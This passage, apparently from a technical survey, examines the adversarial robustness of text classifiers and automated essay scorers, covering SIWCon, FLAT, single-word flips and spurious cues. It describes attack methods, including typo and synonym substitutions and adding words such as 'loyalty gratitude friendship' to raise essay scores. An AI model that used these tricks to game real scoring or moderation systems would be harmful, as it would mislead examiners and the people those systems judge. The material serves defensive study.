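In the same year as ConAAP, Zhan and colleagues published SIWCon (short for "similarizing the influence of words with contrastive learning"), a method with the opposite aim. It narrows the gap between important and unimportant words to protect classifiers against adversarial attacks. Such an attack misspells or replaces a few words of a text until the classifier changes its label, although a person should still give the text its original label. Researchers usually report robustness as accuracy under attack, the share of test examples that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

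Many attacks rank words by importance, much as a heatmap does, and change the important ones first. Zhan and colleagues reason that this order works only because important words have more influence. If every word had a similar, slight influence, changing any one of them should have little effect.

Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence from each word of a ten-word review to get a margin of 6, and altering a word removes its contribution. If three words contribute 2 each and the rest nothing, altering those three brings the margin to zero. If all ten contribute 0.6, altering any three leaves a margin of 4.2, so ranking the words by contribution doesn't help choose which to alter. This arithmetic leaves out the evidence a replacement word adds, which can shift the margin by more than the original word contributed.

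### One term on the other side of the fraction

SIWCon ranks words by gradient length and treats the top and bottom 40% as important and unimportant. For each text $x$ it makes two shortened versions, $x^{\text{imp}}$ without a random selection of the important words and $x^{\text{ump}}$ without a random selection of the unimportant ones. The aim is to minimise the difference between the two average falls in confidence:

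$$\left|\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x^{\text{imp}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x^{\text{ump}})\big]\;\right|$$

This is close to the AOPC difference, which ConAAP tries to make as large as possible. Two large falls would also give a small difference, so Zhan and colleagues add that both falls should be slight. With $S$ defined as for ConAAP, the loss for text $i$ in a batch is

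$$L=-\log\frac{S(x_i^{\text{imp}},x_i^{\text{ump}})+S(x_i,x_i^{\text{ump}})+S(x_i,x_i^{\text{imp}})}{\sum_{j}S(x_i,x_j)+\sum_{j\neq i}\big[S(x_i,x_j^{\text{ump}})+S(x_i,x_j^{\text{imp}})\big]}$$

The numerator brings the intact text and its two shortened versions closer together, and the denominator keeps different texts apart. As in PCT, training adds this loss to the classification loss with a weight $\alpha$. It doesn't require attacked texts.

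Both methods reward similarity between a text and its version without unimportant words. ConAAP penalizes similarity between the text and its version without important words by putting it in the denominator of the loss, while SIWCon rewards it by putting it in the numerator. When "amazing", "dwarfs" and "everything" are removed from the Gosling review, SIWCon therefore trains the model to keep the sentence vector close to the original. In the ConAAP paper, Zhan and colleagues treat that closeness as a symptom of pathology.

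### Results on eighteen combinations

Zhan and colleagues trained an LSTM, a TextCNN and BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, SST-2 and IMDB. They attacked 600 test examples with DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, and with TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. They also combined SIWCon with adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. They made these texts from a tenth of the training set, using the same attack they later tested.

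The table averages their results over the three models and three datasets. Accuracy under attack is in per cent, and the last three columns average over both attacks.

| Training | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Both attacks | AOPC comp. | AOPC suff. | AOPC difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.22 | 4.48 | 6.85 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| SIWCon | 24.70 | 11.00 | 17.85 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.037 |
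| Adversarial | 52.30 | 14.96 | 33.63 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Adversarial and SIWCon | 61.59 | 20.59 | 41.09 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.030 |

Zhan and colleagues give slightly different averages in their text. They write that SIWCon raised accuracy under attack from 6.85% to 17.45% without adversarial training and from 33.63% to 40.98% with it, while the gap fell by 0.017 and 0.016 respectively. (One comprehensiveness value in their results, 0.303, must be a typo for 0.030, since only 0.030 fits the two values beside it. The averages here use 0.030.) Accuracy on intact texts changed by less than one point on average.

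In all 36 comparisons with and without SIWCon, the gap shrank and accuracy under attack rose, but the size of the gain varied a lot. BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 9.67% to 60.33% under DeepWordBug and from 8.33% to 30.67% under TextFooler. Without these two results, the average gain over ordinary training would be 7.8 points instead of 11.0. BERT's large gain is surprising because SIWCon has little weight in its training. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.005 and temperature of 1.5, the SIWCon term can change the total loss by at most about 0.013. That might still matter late in training, when the classification loss is also close to zero.

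SIWCon helped more against typos than against synonyms. The LSTM and TextCNN look each word up in a fixed list of embeddings, which often lacks misspelt words. A typo therefore probably affects these models much as a deletion does, and SIWCon trains them to tolerate deletions. A synonym, however, has its own embedding, which the model may associate with the wrong label.

SIWCon narrowed the gap in different ways with and without adversarial training. When Zhan and colleagues added it to ordinary training, important words lost influence and unimportant words kept about the same amount. With adversarial training, important words kept most of their influence and unimportant words gained some. For the TextCNN on IMDB, trained and tested with TextFooler, accuracy under attack rose from 9.00% to 22.67%, but AOPC sufficiency also rose from 0.024 to 0.096, which means the model came to depend more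 on its low-ranked words. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of giving those words only slight influence.

The individual figures also seem noisy. SIWCon without adversarial training doesn't use an attack during training, so its gap should be the same whichever attack is used to test it. But for BERT on IMDB, Zhan and colleagues report a gap of 0.015 in the DeepWordBug results and 0.031 in the TextFooler results. Unless they changed the settings, this difference of 0.016 comes from training the same model twice. It is almost as large as SIWCon's average effect. They describe their results as averages of five runs, but nearly every accuracy under attack is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, as a single run on 300 examples would give. With so few examples, an accuracy of 10% has a margin of error of more than three percentage points. Noise is unlikely to explain 36 changes in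 the same direction, but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

### Is the smaller gap the cause?

Zhan and colleagues asked whether a model would be more robust if important and unimportant words had similar influence. They concluded that it would, because robustness and the gap changed together. Their results for adversarial training count against a simple version of that claim. The table shows the AOPC difference, with accuracy under DeepWordBug in brackets.

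| Model and data | Ordinary | SIWCon | Adversarial | Adversarial and SIWCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST-2 | 0.061 (4.67%) | 0.054 (12.00%) | 0.072 (46.33%) | 0.052 (55.33%) |
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.064 (0.30%) | 0.007 (15.67%) | 0.059 (47.67%) | 0.004 (56.67%) |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.036 (12.33%) | 0.015 (22.33%) | 0.048 (51.67%) | 0.041 (64.67%) |

For the LSTM on SST-2, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack tenfold while the gap grew. The pattern was the same for BERT on IMDB, whose most robust version has a larger gap than the ordinary model. A smaller gap is therefore not necessary for robustness. It also isn't enough for high robustness. SIWCon alone almost closed the LSTM's gap on IMDB, but the model was still far easier to attack than the adversarially trained version, which had a gap of 0.059.

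These cases are a minority, since adversarial training narrowed the gap in 14 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack. A smaller gap may often accompany robustness without causing it. A model that becomes less sensitive to any change in its input would lose less confidence when important words are removed, and would also be harder to attack.

If shrinking the gap makes a classifier harder to attack, larger reductions should bring larger gains in accuracy under attack. Among the nine models trained with SIWCon alone, the rank correlation between the two is 0.84 under DeepWordBug but only 0.24 under TextFooler. The DeepWordBug result fits the claim, but there could be another explanation. If DeepWordBug's typos act like deletions, the gap and the accuracy under attack both largely measure how well the model copes with missing words.

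Zhan and colleagues ran an ablation for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, replacing the deletions based on word importance with random ones.

| Training | DeepWordBug: accuracy, % | Gap | TextFooler: accuracy, % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.67 | 0.046 | 8.33 | 0.046 |
| Random deletions | 38.67 | 0.021 | 22.34 | 0.024 |
| SIWCon | 60.33 | 0.015 | 30.67 | 0.016 |

Deleting words at random achieved more than half of SIWCon's gain in accuracy and about three quarters or more of its reduction in the gap. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training the model to treat shortened texts like intact ones, whichever words are missing. Choosing the words by importance added 22 points under DeepWordBug and 8 under TextFooler. This is the paper's best evidence that word influence itself matters, but it comes from one model on one dataset.

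### Robustness with important words in charge

*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) starts from nearly the opposite idea, that a model should rely on a few important words and treat their synonyms as equally important. In one example, TextFooler replaced "treat" with "cure" in the review "jacquot's tosca is a treat". An LSTM with ordinary adversarial training labelled both versions positive, but apparently for different reasons, since integrated gradients ranked "treat" as the most important word in the original and "is" as the most important in the altered version.

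Their method, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), learns a score $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The score depends on the word alone, so "treat" is equally important in every review, whereas an attribution method scores it afresh each time. During training, a random mask keeps each word with probability $\phi$ and removes it otherwise. The model then learns from the intact and attacked texts by minimising

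$$L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\left|\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x'_i}\right|$$

The sum covers the words the attack replaced, and it brings the score of each original word $x_i$ close to that of its substitute $x'_i$. The prediction loss also includes a reward, with weight $\beta$, for the entropy of the masks, so the scores of words that don't affect the prediction move towards 0.5. The scores of useful words move towards 1. At test time, the model multiplies each embedding by its word's score, which roughly halves the embeddings of irrelevant words and leaves those of important words almost unchanged.

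Chen and Ji tested an LSTM, a convolutional network, BERT and DeBERTa, a later model in the BERT family. They used the datasets SST-2, IMDB, AG News and TREC, which contains questions sorted into six types. They attacked the models with the synonym-based attacks TextFooler and PWWS. They also used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the integrated-gradients rankings for each original text and its attacked version. The table shows their results averaged over all models and datasets, and the last column is also averaged over both attacks.

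| Training | Accuracy under TextFooler, % | Accuracy under PWWS, % | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.96 | 25.91 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial | 25.78 | 36.19 | 0.58 |
| FLAT | 35.07 | 42.24 | 0.66 |

Adversarial training made the models more accurate under attack without making their rankings more consistent. FLAT improved both, and its models were more accurate under attack than those given ordinary adversarial training in all 32 comparisons. Models trained with FLAT on TextFooler's examples also did better than the other models against six attacks they had not been trained on. Some of those attacks remained very effective, and one reduced the DeBERTa model's accuracy to 1.37%.

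The size of these gains is also uncertain. A convolutional network trained with FLAT against PWWS had 14.83% accuracy on SST-2 under PWWS. The same kind of network trained against TextFooler reached 42.56% under PWWS, although its training did not include that attack. In an ablation with the LSTM on SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 17.76% to 9.99% without the penalty on synonym scores, to 8.18% without the entropy reward, and to 8.35% without either. With both terms removed, FLAT should be almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, which scored 12.36% in the main results. Differences of about four points may therefore be noise.

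FLAT's results suggest that a model can become harder to attack while relying mainly on important words, but they don't show that a wide gap is compatible with robustness. Rank correlation measures how similarly two heatmaps rank words, and the rankings can match perfectly even when the words have little influence. Chen and Ji would need a deletion test to find out whether FLAT widened the gap, narrowed it or left it unchanged.

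### Words that flip a prediction from outside

SIWCon and the AOPC difference concern the words already in a text, but an attack can also insert new words, which can matter as much. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that inserting the word "online" caused multiple business articles to be classified as technology. A heatmap of the original article cannot show the effect of a word that isn't in it, as with the missing name "John".

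Xu and colleagues measure this weakness word by word. The single-word flip capability of a word $w$, written $\kappa(w)$, is the share of correctly classified training sentences whose label changes when $w$ replaces some word in the sentence. One successful position is enough. The classifier's single-word robustness, $\rho$, is the share of all pairs of a sentence and a vocabulary word for which no position changes the label. The two are related by

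$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w)$$

where $|V|$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. If a vocabulary had only two words, one able to flip 75% of sentences and the other 25%, $\rho$ would be 50%.

Trying every word in every position gave exact values for BERT. This took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for Rotten Tomatoes. Robustness was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on Rotten Tomatoes. On Rotten Tomatoes, 95% of the vocabulary could each flip the prediction for at least 12.4% of the reviews, and the top 0.1% of words could each flip at least 49.4%. For AG News, these figures were 6.5% and 38.7%.

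These measures do not require the altered sentence to be fluent or to keep its meaning. If "awful" replaces "brilliant" in a favourable review, the label ought to change, but the flip still counts against the classifier. Losing the old word can also be enough to cause a flip. If a review is positive only because of "brilliant", replacing that word with almost anything would flip the label, which would raise the flip capability of nearly the whole vocabulary. This may be why such a large majority of words can flip one review in eight. If so, training that makes predictions depend on a few important words could lower $\rho$ even if no replacement word gained influence over the classifier.

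To improve robustness, Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on texts with one word replaced, often with one that the gradient suggested would cause an error. In their 2025 journal version, they report that this raised $\rho$ by an average of 14.6 points for BERT and 13.9 for DistilBERT over four datasets. The success rate of their own single-word attack fell by 30.4 and 21.2 points, respectively.

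A high $\rho$ does not make a classifier safe, because an attacker needs only one word that works. On Rotten Tomatoes, the new training raised BERT's $\rho$ to 99.8% on training reviews. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, the remaining 0.2% leaves an attacker about 60 usable words per review on average. On test reviews, $\rho$ was 83.1%, and the single-word attack succeeded 61.8% of the time.

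### The experiment that would separate the explanations

Neither 2023 paper by Zhan and colleagues reports attacks on a model with a widened gap. The ConAAP paper leaves robustness to future work, and the SIWCon paper compares its models only with ordinarily and adversarially trained ones. Both papers use the same three kinds of model and include the Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB datasets. Someone could therefore train ordinary, gap-widened and gap-narrowed versions from the same starting weights and attack them on the same examples. If the gap itself determines robustness, the gap-widened models should be easier to attack than the ordinary ones.

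Published figures cannot replace this experiment because they vary too much between nominally similar models. For BERT adversarially trained on SST-2 and tested with TextFooler, Zhan and colleagues report 34.67% accuracy under attack, while Chen and Ji report 5.60%. Zhan and colleagues had almost ten times as many training sentences and attacked only a tenth of them, whereas Chen and Ji attacked their whole training set and repeated the process several times.

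PCT would be a better test of a wide gap's effect than ConAAP, because it widens the gap by deletion alone. ConAAP also pushes the vectors of misspelt texts away from the original, whereas adversarial training teaches the model to give such texts the original label. If a ConAAP model were easy to fool with typos, the cause could be this part of its training rather than the gap.

The comparison should also include attacks that choose words in a random order. Part of the rationale for SIWCon is that it leaves attackers without a useful ranking of words. If that were its only effect, its advantage should disappear against random-order attacks, which don't use a ranking. Any remaining advantage would mean that the predictions themselves had become more stable.

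People would also have to read the altered texts, because accuracy under attack counts every changed prediction as an error. When Xu and colleagues asked annotators to check TextFooler's successful attacks on Rotten Tomatoes, only 69% of the altered reviews had kept their original label. For most of the others, changing the prediction may have been correct. A model that relies little on important words would score well on these reviews because its prediction would stay the same when the meaning changed.

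## When is the dependence a failure and not a quirk?

A classifier that relies on low-ranked words may still label almost every ordinary text correctly, so this reliance isn't obviously a failure. People who consider it one cite the consequences of trusting the heatmap or the classifier's confidence.

Suppose an auditor reads the heatmaps of removed comments to check whether a comment filter treats religions fairly. The heatmaps highlight insults but not the names of religions, although the filter depends on both. The auditor will then approve a filter that should have failed. This argument is sound, but sometimes only the heatmap is at fault, not the classifier. In "Brilliant, moving film", leave-one-out highlights "film" even though the classifier responds sensibly. A better attribution method would fix that without any change to the classifier.

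High confidence on nonsense can also be a failure when a service acts automatically on confident predictions and sends only uncertain cases to a person. Gupta and colleagues found that RoBERTa called the review "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" negative with 99.96% confidence. After they deleted the lowest-ranked half of its tokens, it read "a–n won do to franchise", and the confidence was still 99.96%, so no confidence threshold could separate the two texts. This was typical, since RoBERTa's average confidence on damaged SST-2 sentences stayed above 99%. The rule fails only if such texts reach the classifier, though, and a separate check for nonsense could catch some of them.

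### Cues that rank high and cues that rank low

Influence hidden from the heatmap should also be harder to find than a spurious cue that ranks high. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, use the example of "Spielberg", a name that appears in many favourable reviews but is not itself praise. To find such words, they trained a simple classifier on word counts and kept only the words with large weights, 366 of them for film reviews. They then matched each sentence $s$ containing a word $w$ with the most similar sentence $s^*$ that had another word in its place, and averaged the difference in labels over all $N$ such sentences:

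$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,:\,w\in s}(y_s-y_{s^*})$$

Positive sentences have the label 1 and negative ones −1. A positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing". This pair contributes the difference between its labels, 2, which suggests that "refreshing" is genuine evidence. A sentence about Spielberg's directing matched one about the directing of someone called Kevin. Both were positive, so this pair contributes 0.

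This search excludes words with small weights. The same procedure, if it started from a neural classifier's top-ranked words, would miss any influential word at the bottom of the ranking.

A high rank does not guarantee discovery either. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built models that verifiably relied on artefacts in their training data. Explanations did not help users who did not know which artefact to look for, especially when it was something like a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated reliance that did not exist. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods.

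Words should be easier to check than blur, but some spurious words look plausible. In *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*, Guo, Han and Huang (2021) trained a BERT-based model to sort Chinese news into four topics. The model treated "team" as strong evidence of sport, and inserting the word into a sentence about education changed the prediction to sport. Someone who saw "team" highlighted in a sports article might well have found it reassuring. A high rank therefore draws an auditor's attention to a bad cue, but the auditor still has to recognise that it is bad.

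Some searches don't use a ranking at all. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. Before they trained RoBERTa on these reviews, the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal space included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing". Chew and colleagues turned this shift into a score:

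$$\text{spurious score}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(\mathcal N_i^{\text{before}})-f^*(\mathcal N_i^{\text{after}})\right|$$

Here $\mathcal N_i$ is the word's $i$-th nearest neighbour, $K$ is 100, and $f^*$ is the probability of one class according to a reference model. "Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points and "film" scored 0.03. In each of three unmanipulated datasets, human judges confirmed that five or six of the ten highest-scoring words were spurious.

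This method could expose a low-ranked word if training had shifted the word's meaning towards one class. It would be less useful for a word that matters only in combination with others. Judges confirmed "not" as one of the spurious words in SST-2, since it is neither praise nor blame. But deleting it from "not boring" reverses the opinion, so such words are hard to judge one at a time.

### Essay scores that survive missing words

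The case for calling this dependence a failure is strongest when a score affects someone's life. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, note that automatic essay scores can affect college applications and visas, and that Ohio's schools used such scoring without human intervention. They tested SkipFlow, MANN (a network that compares an essay with stored examples of each grade) and a scorer built on BERT on essays by high-school students. These models predict a score instead of a class, so the relevant output is the score rather than the model's confidence.

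Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank the words in each essay by importance, then deleted words starting with the least important. They measured performance by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human scores and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The BERT scorer's average kappa was 0.74, and it kept at least 95% of its original kappa after a quarter of the words were deleted. The other models tolerated more deletion. Singla and colleagues conclude that the models' scores depend on 30–50% of the words.

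They call this overstability, meaning that a large change to an essay hardly changes its score. They also asked two experts with more than five years in language testing to compare altered essays with the originals. In nearly all the overstability tests, which also included shuffled sentences and added falsehoods, both experts said the score should fall. They often said they could not understand the altered versions. A writing test should measure grammar and coherence, among other things, so the defence that a reader can still guess the meaning is weaker than it would be for a film review.

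The evidence has some weaknesses. One of the paper's examples, with 40% of the words deleted, includes the still readable sentence "A time that I was patient was last year at cheer competition." Kappa describes agreement over a set of essays, so some individual scores may have changed considerably. Most of the attribution for the BERT scorer went to markers that BERT adds at the beginning and end of a text, which makes the ranking of the words themselves less informative.

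Deleting the lowest-ranked 40% of words changed MANN's scores by less than 1%, whereas an earlier test that deleted a similar share had lowered them by 20%. The heatmap therefore correctly showed that the low-ranked words had little influence. The fault was that the model ignored words that should have influenced its predictions.

### Three added words

The same models were also oversensitive, meaning that a small change to an essay could greatly change its score. Singla and colleagues started with "the" repeated several times and used gradients to replace each copy with whichever word moved the score furthest in the desired direction. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by an average of half the scoring range. Across the three models and five questions, three-word additions raised the scores of between 41% and 100% of essays.

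Overstability and oversensitivity can occur together if a model gives a lot of weight to a few words and little to the rest. Deleting the other words then barely changes the model's output, while adding one of the influential words changes it a lot. The added words received about three times as much attribution as words in normal essays, so they were visible in the heatmap.

Singla and colleagues used this for a defence. They trained a small LSTM to read the attribution scores of an essay and decide whether someone had added such words. It was right 94.3% of the time on added words that it had not seen in training. Against overstability, they used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to measure how predictable an essay's language is. For an essay of $N$ words, perplexity is

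$$P=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If GPT-2 gives every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. A detector trained only on normal essays flags those with unusual perplexity. It recognised at least 98% of shuffled essays and about 80–83% of essays with words replaced by similar ones. Singla and colleagues give no figure for essays with low-ranked words deleted, although that was their main example of overstability.

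In the same study, three experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool a testing company's deployed scoring models. The detectors caught most repetition, nonsense and inserted words, with an F1 score of 0.89. They did much worse on bad grammar and partly copied questions (0.48), which honest candidates also produce. Sending flagged essays to a human rater is therefore safer than rejecting them automatically.

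### Newer scorers

These results don't hold for every current scorer. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that their employer, Acuity Insights, built on GPT-5 models. It rates short answers about workplace and study situations on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a second copy of the entire answer to the end lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, whereas an earlier transformer-based scorer had given higher scores for such copying. Off-topic answers scored much lower.

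The system also tolerated spelling errors. When Walsh and Ivan altered 30% of the characters at random, the average score was 2.98. They consider this desirable because the test measures skills such as teamwork, and spelling is irrelevant to it. In a writing test, the same tolerance would be a fault. They did not test deleting words by attribution, so it is unknown whether this system shares the older models' weakness.

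Newer models can still give misleading reasons. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested 25 language models of up to about 10 billion parameters on English essays. They used another model to worsen one aspect of good essays, such as grammar, and then pushed the scorer's internal vectors in the direction associated with either that aspect or a different one. The two pushes had almost the same effect on the score, with the matching one having an advantage of only about 2%. A separate grammar mark from such a model might therefore reveal little about an essay's grammar. These were base models that had not been further trained to score essays or follow instructions, so the result may not apply to deployed systems.

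The Duolingo English Test limits the problem by counting each rating from a language model towards only one part of the writing score. The company can then measure that part's contribution without relying on the model's explanation of its ratings.

### The case for a quirk

High accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't show that the dependence is harmless. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a bad cue can be just as useful in both. The news classifier that associated "team" with sport was 98.92% accurate on its test set. RoBERTa was 95.7% accurate on Amazon reviews in which "book" and "movie" still predicted the label, but only 53.3% accurate on reviews that contained either word after Chew and colleagues removed this pattern. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) similarly criticises testing essay scorers only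 by their agreement with human scores on a held-out part of the same dataset.

The spurious cues in these examples may well rank high. The examples show that a classifier can score well on ordinary accuracy and still have a serious fault, but they don't show that relying on low-ranked words usually leads to one.

Redundancy is a better defence, because some tasks really do need only a few words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested this by shuffling the words of a sentence and running BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) again. They used only examples that the models had classified correctly, balanced so that guessing would give 50%. If $p$ is the accuracy after shuffling, in per cent, their measure of sensitivity to word order is

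$$s=\frac{100-p}{100-50}$$

It is 0 if shuffling makes no difference and 1 if it reduces the model to guessing.

| Task | Correct after shuffling, % | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.69 | 0.99 |
| Does one text entail another? (RTE) | 75.69 | 0.49 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 83.19 | 0.34 |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 84.04 | 0.32 |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.42 | 0.21 |

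The grammar result shows that the models could use word order when the task required it. In reviews, a single word is often enough to determine the sentiment. Pham and colleagues took the SST-2 sentences that RoBERTa still classified correctly after each of five shuffles, about 65% of the test examples, and looked up the word that LIME ranked as most important. When a dictionary listed that word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time.

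They conclude that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of all SST-2 sentences. But the dictionary contained only about 57% of the top-ranked words, so the direct evidence covers roughly 37% of the sentences. The 60% figure seems to assume that the words missing from the dictionary are just as informative.

Pham and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to detect swapped words before training it on each task, which made it more sensitive to word order on all the tasks they tried. Average accuracy rose from 72.20% to 73.21% on RTE but fell slightly on the movie reviews in SST-2, from 94.50% to 94.22%, so the added sensitivity didn't help there.

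People would still call "the film's performances are thrilling" positive if its words were shuffled. But "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words and express opposite opinions, so a classifier that ignores order must get one of them wrong, even if such pairs are too rare to affect its accuracy much. Ignoring order is also harder to defend in QNLI. RoBERTa classified a passage as answering "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?", and it made the same prediction with 99% confidence after Pham and colleagues swapped "Phillips" and "Apollo". The swapped question asks how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, which the passage does not answer.

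Shuffling a text's words shows that keywords may legitimately be enough for one task and not for another. But it keeps every word, so it can't show whether a classifier could work without the low-ranked ones.

People can also understand sentences with missing or disordered words. Pham and colleagues cite research in which people recovered the most plausible meaning of a sentence despite its word order. This makes a classifier's confidence defensible when only "thrilling performances" remains of the input, but not when only "did" remains. On several tasks, people did far worse than the model on such shortened inputs, so the comparison with human reading is often evidence that the model's dependence is a failure.

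Function words carry negation and context, so a classifier should sometimes depend on them even if they look unimportant. For example, a classifier is right to rely on the "not" in "not boring", even if an attribution method mistakenly ranks it last. But this doesn't justify a prediction that stays the same after every relevant word has been removed.

### Judging a particular classifier

A useful first check is to have people label the remnant without seeing the original, with "cannot tell" as an option. They should also see some intact texts, because crowd workers in the study by Gupta and colleagues judged about 8% of the unaltered sentences meaningless. If people agree with the model's label, its confidence may be justified. For an essay, people should judge whether the remnant deserves the same score, because a readable essay can still be badly written.

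The effect should also hold across several attribution methods and ways of removing words, since the choice of removal can change which method looks best. If an influential word ranks low under gradient attribution but high under leave-one-out, the gradient heatmap is misleading. The classifier may be fine, or it may rely on a spurious cue that the leave-one-out heatmap would reveal. If deletion, masking and plausible replacements all give the same result, broken grammar is an unlikely explanation.

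Realistic inputs matter because few people submit reviews with the lowest-ranked words missing. Testers can use misspelt, truncated or badly transcribed texts, or complete texts in which a suspected word appears in new contexts. They should also consider whether anyone has a reason to cheat. An exam candidate, for example, has a strong incentive to find three words that raise every score, and could share them with others.

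Finally, the dependence is more serious when a decision relies on the classifier's explanation or confidence. An unreliable heatmap does little harm if nobody uses it, and overconfidence matters less if a person reads every text. Both matter more when a service rejects people automatically and then shows them the heatmap as the reason. The same classifier can therefore be acceptable for sorting film reviews by topic but not for marking exams.

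### An illustration from comment moderation

An imaginary filter removes comments automatically when its confidence in "toxic" is at least 0.95. It sends less certain cases to a moderator and shows a gradient heatmap to anyone who appeals. The filter removes the comment "Only an idiot would move to Canada in winter", and the heatmap ranks "idiot" first and "Canada" last. The confidences below are invented, but "Canada" is a plausible cue, because Chew and colleagues found that training on a set of online comments moved the word close to insults in the model's internal space.

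| Text | Confidence in "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Only an idiot would move to Canada in winter | 0.97 |
| Only an would move to Canada in winter | 0.96 |
| Only an optimist would move to Canada in winter | 0.95 |
| Only an idiot would move to in winter | 0.41 |
| Only an idiot would move to Norway in winter | 0.38 |

Without "idiot", people would find nothing toxic in the comment, so the filter's confidence of 0.96 is unjustified. Deleting words and replacing them give similar results, so broken grammar isn't the main cause. Leave-one-out would rank "Canada" first, because removing it lowers the confidence by 0.56, while removing "idiot" lowers it by only 0.01. Switching to this attribution method would therefore reveal the filter's reliance on "Canada", but the filter would still need retraining.

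Someone might really write the versions with "optimist" and "Norway". The filter would remove the harmless "optimist" version without a moderator seeing it, and give the insulting "Norway" version a low toxicity score. Someone who appealed against the removal of the original comment would see "idiot" highlighted and believe that the insult was the reason. The dependence is therefore a failure, even though the filter labelled the original comment correctly.

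In a comment with two insults, the small effect of the top-ranked word could be harmless redundancy, as with the two words of praise in "Brilliant, moving film". That would be the explanation if replacing "Canada" made no difference and only deleting both insults brought the confidence close to zero.
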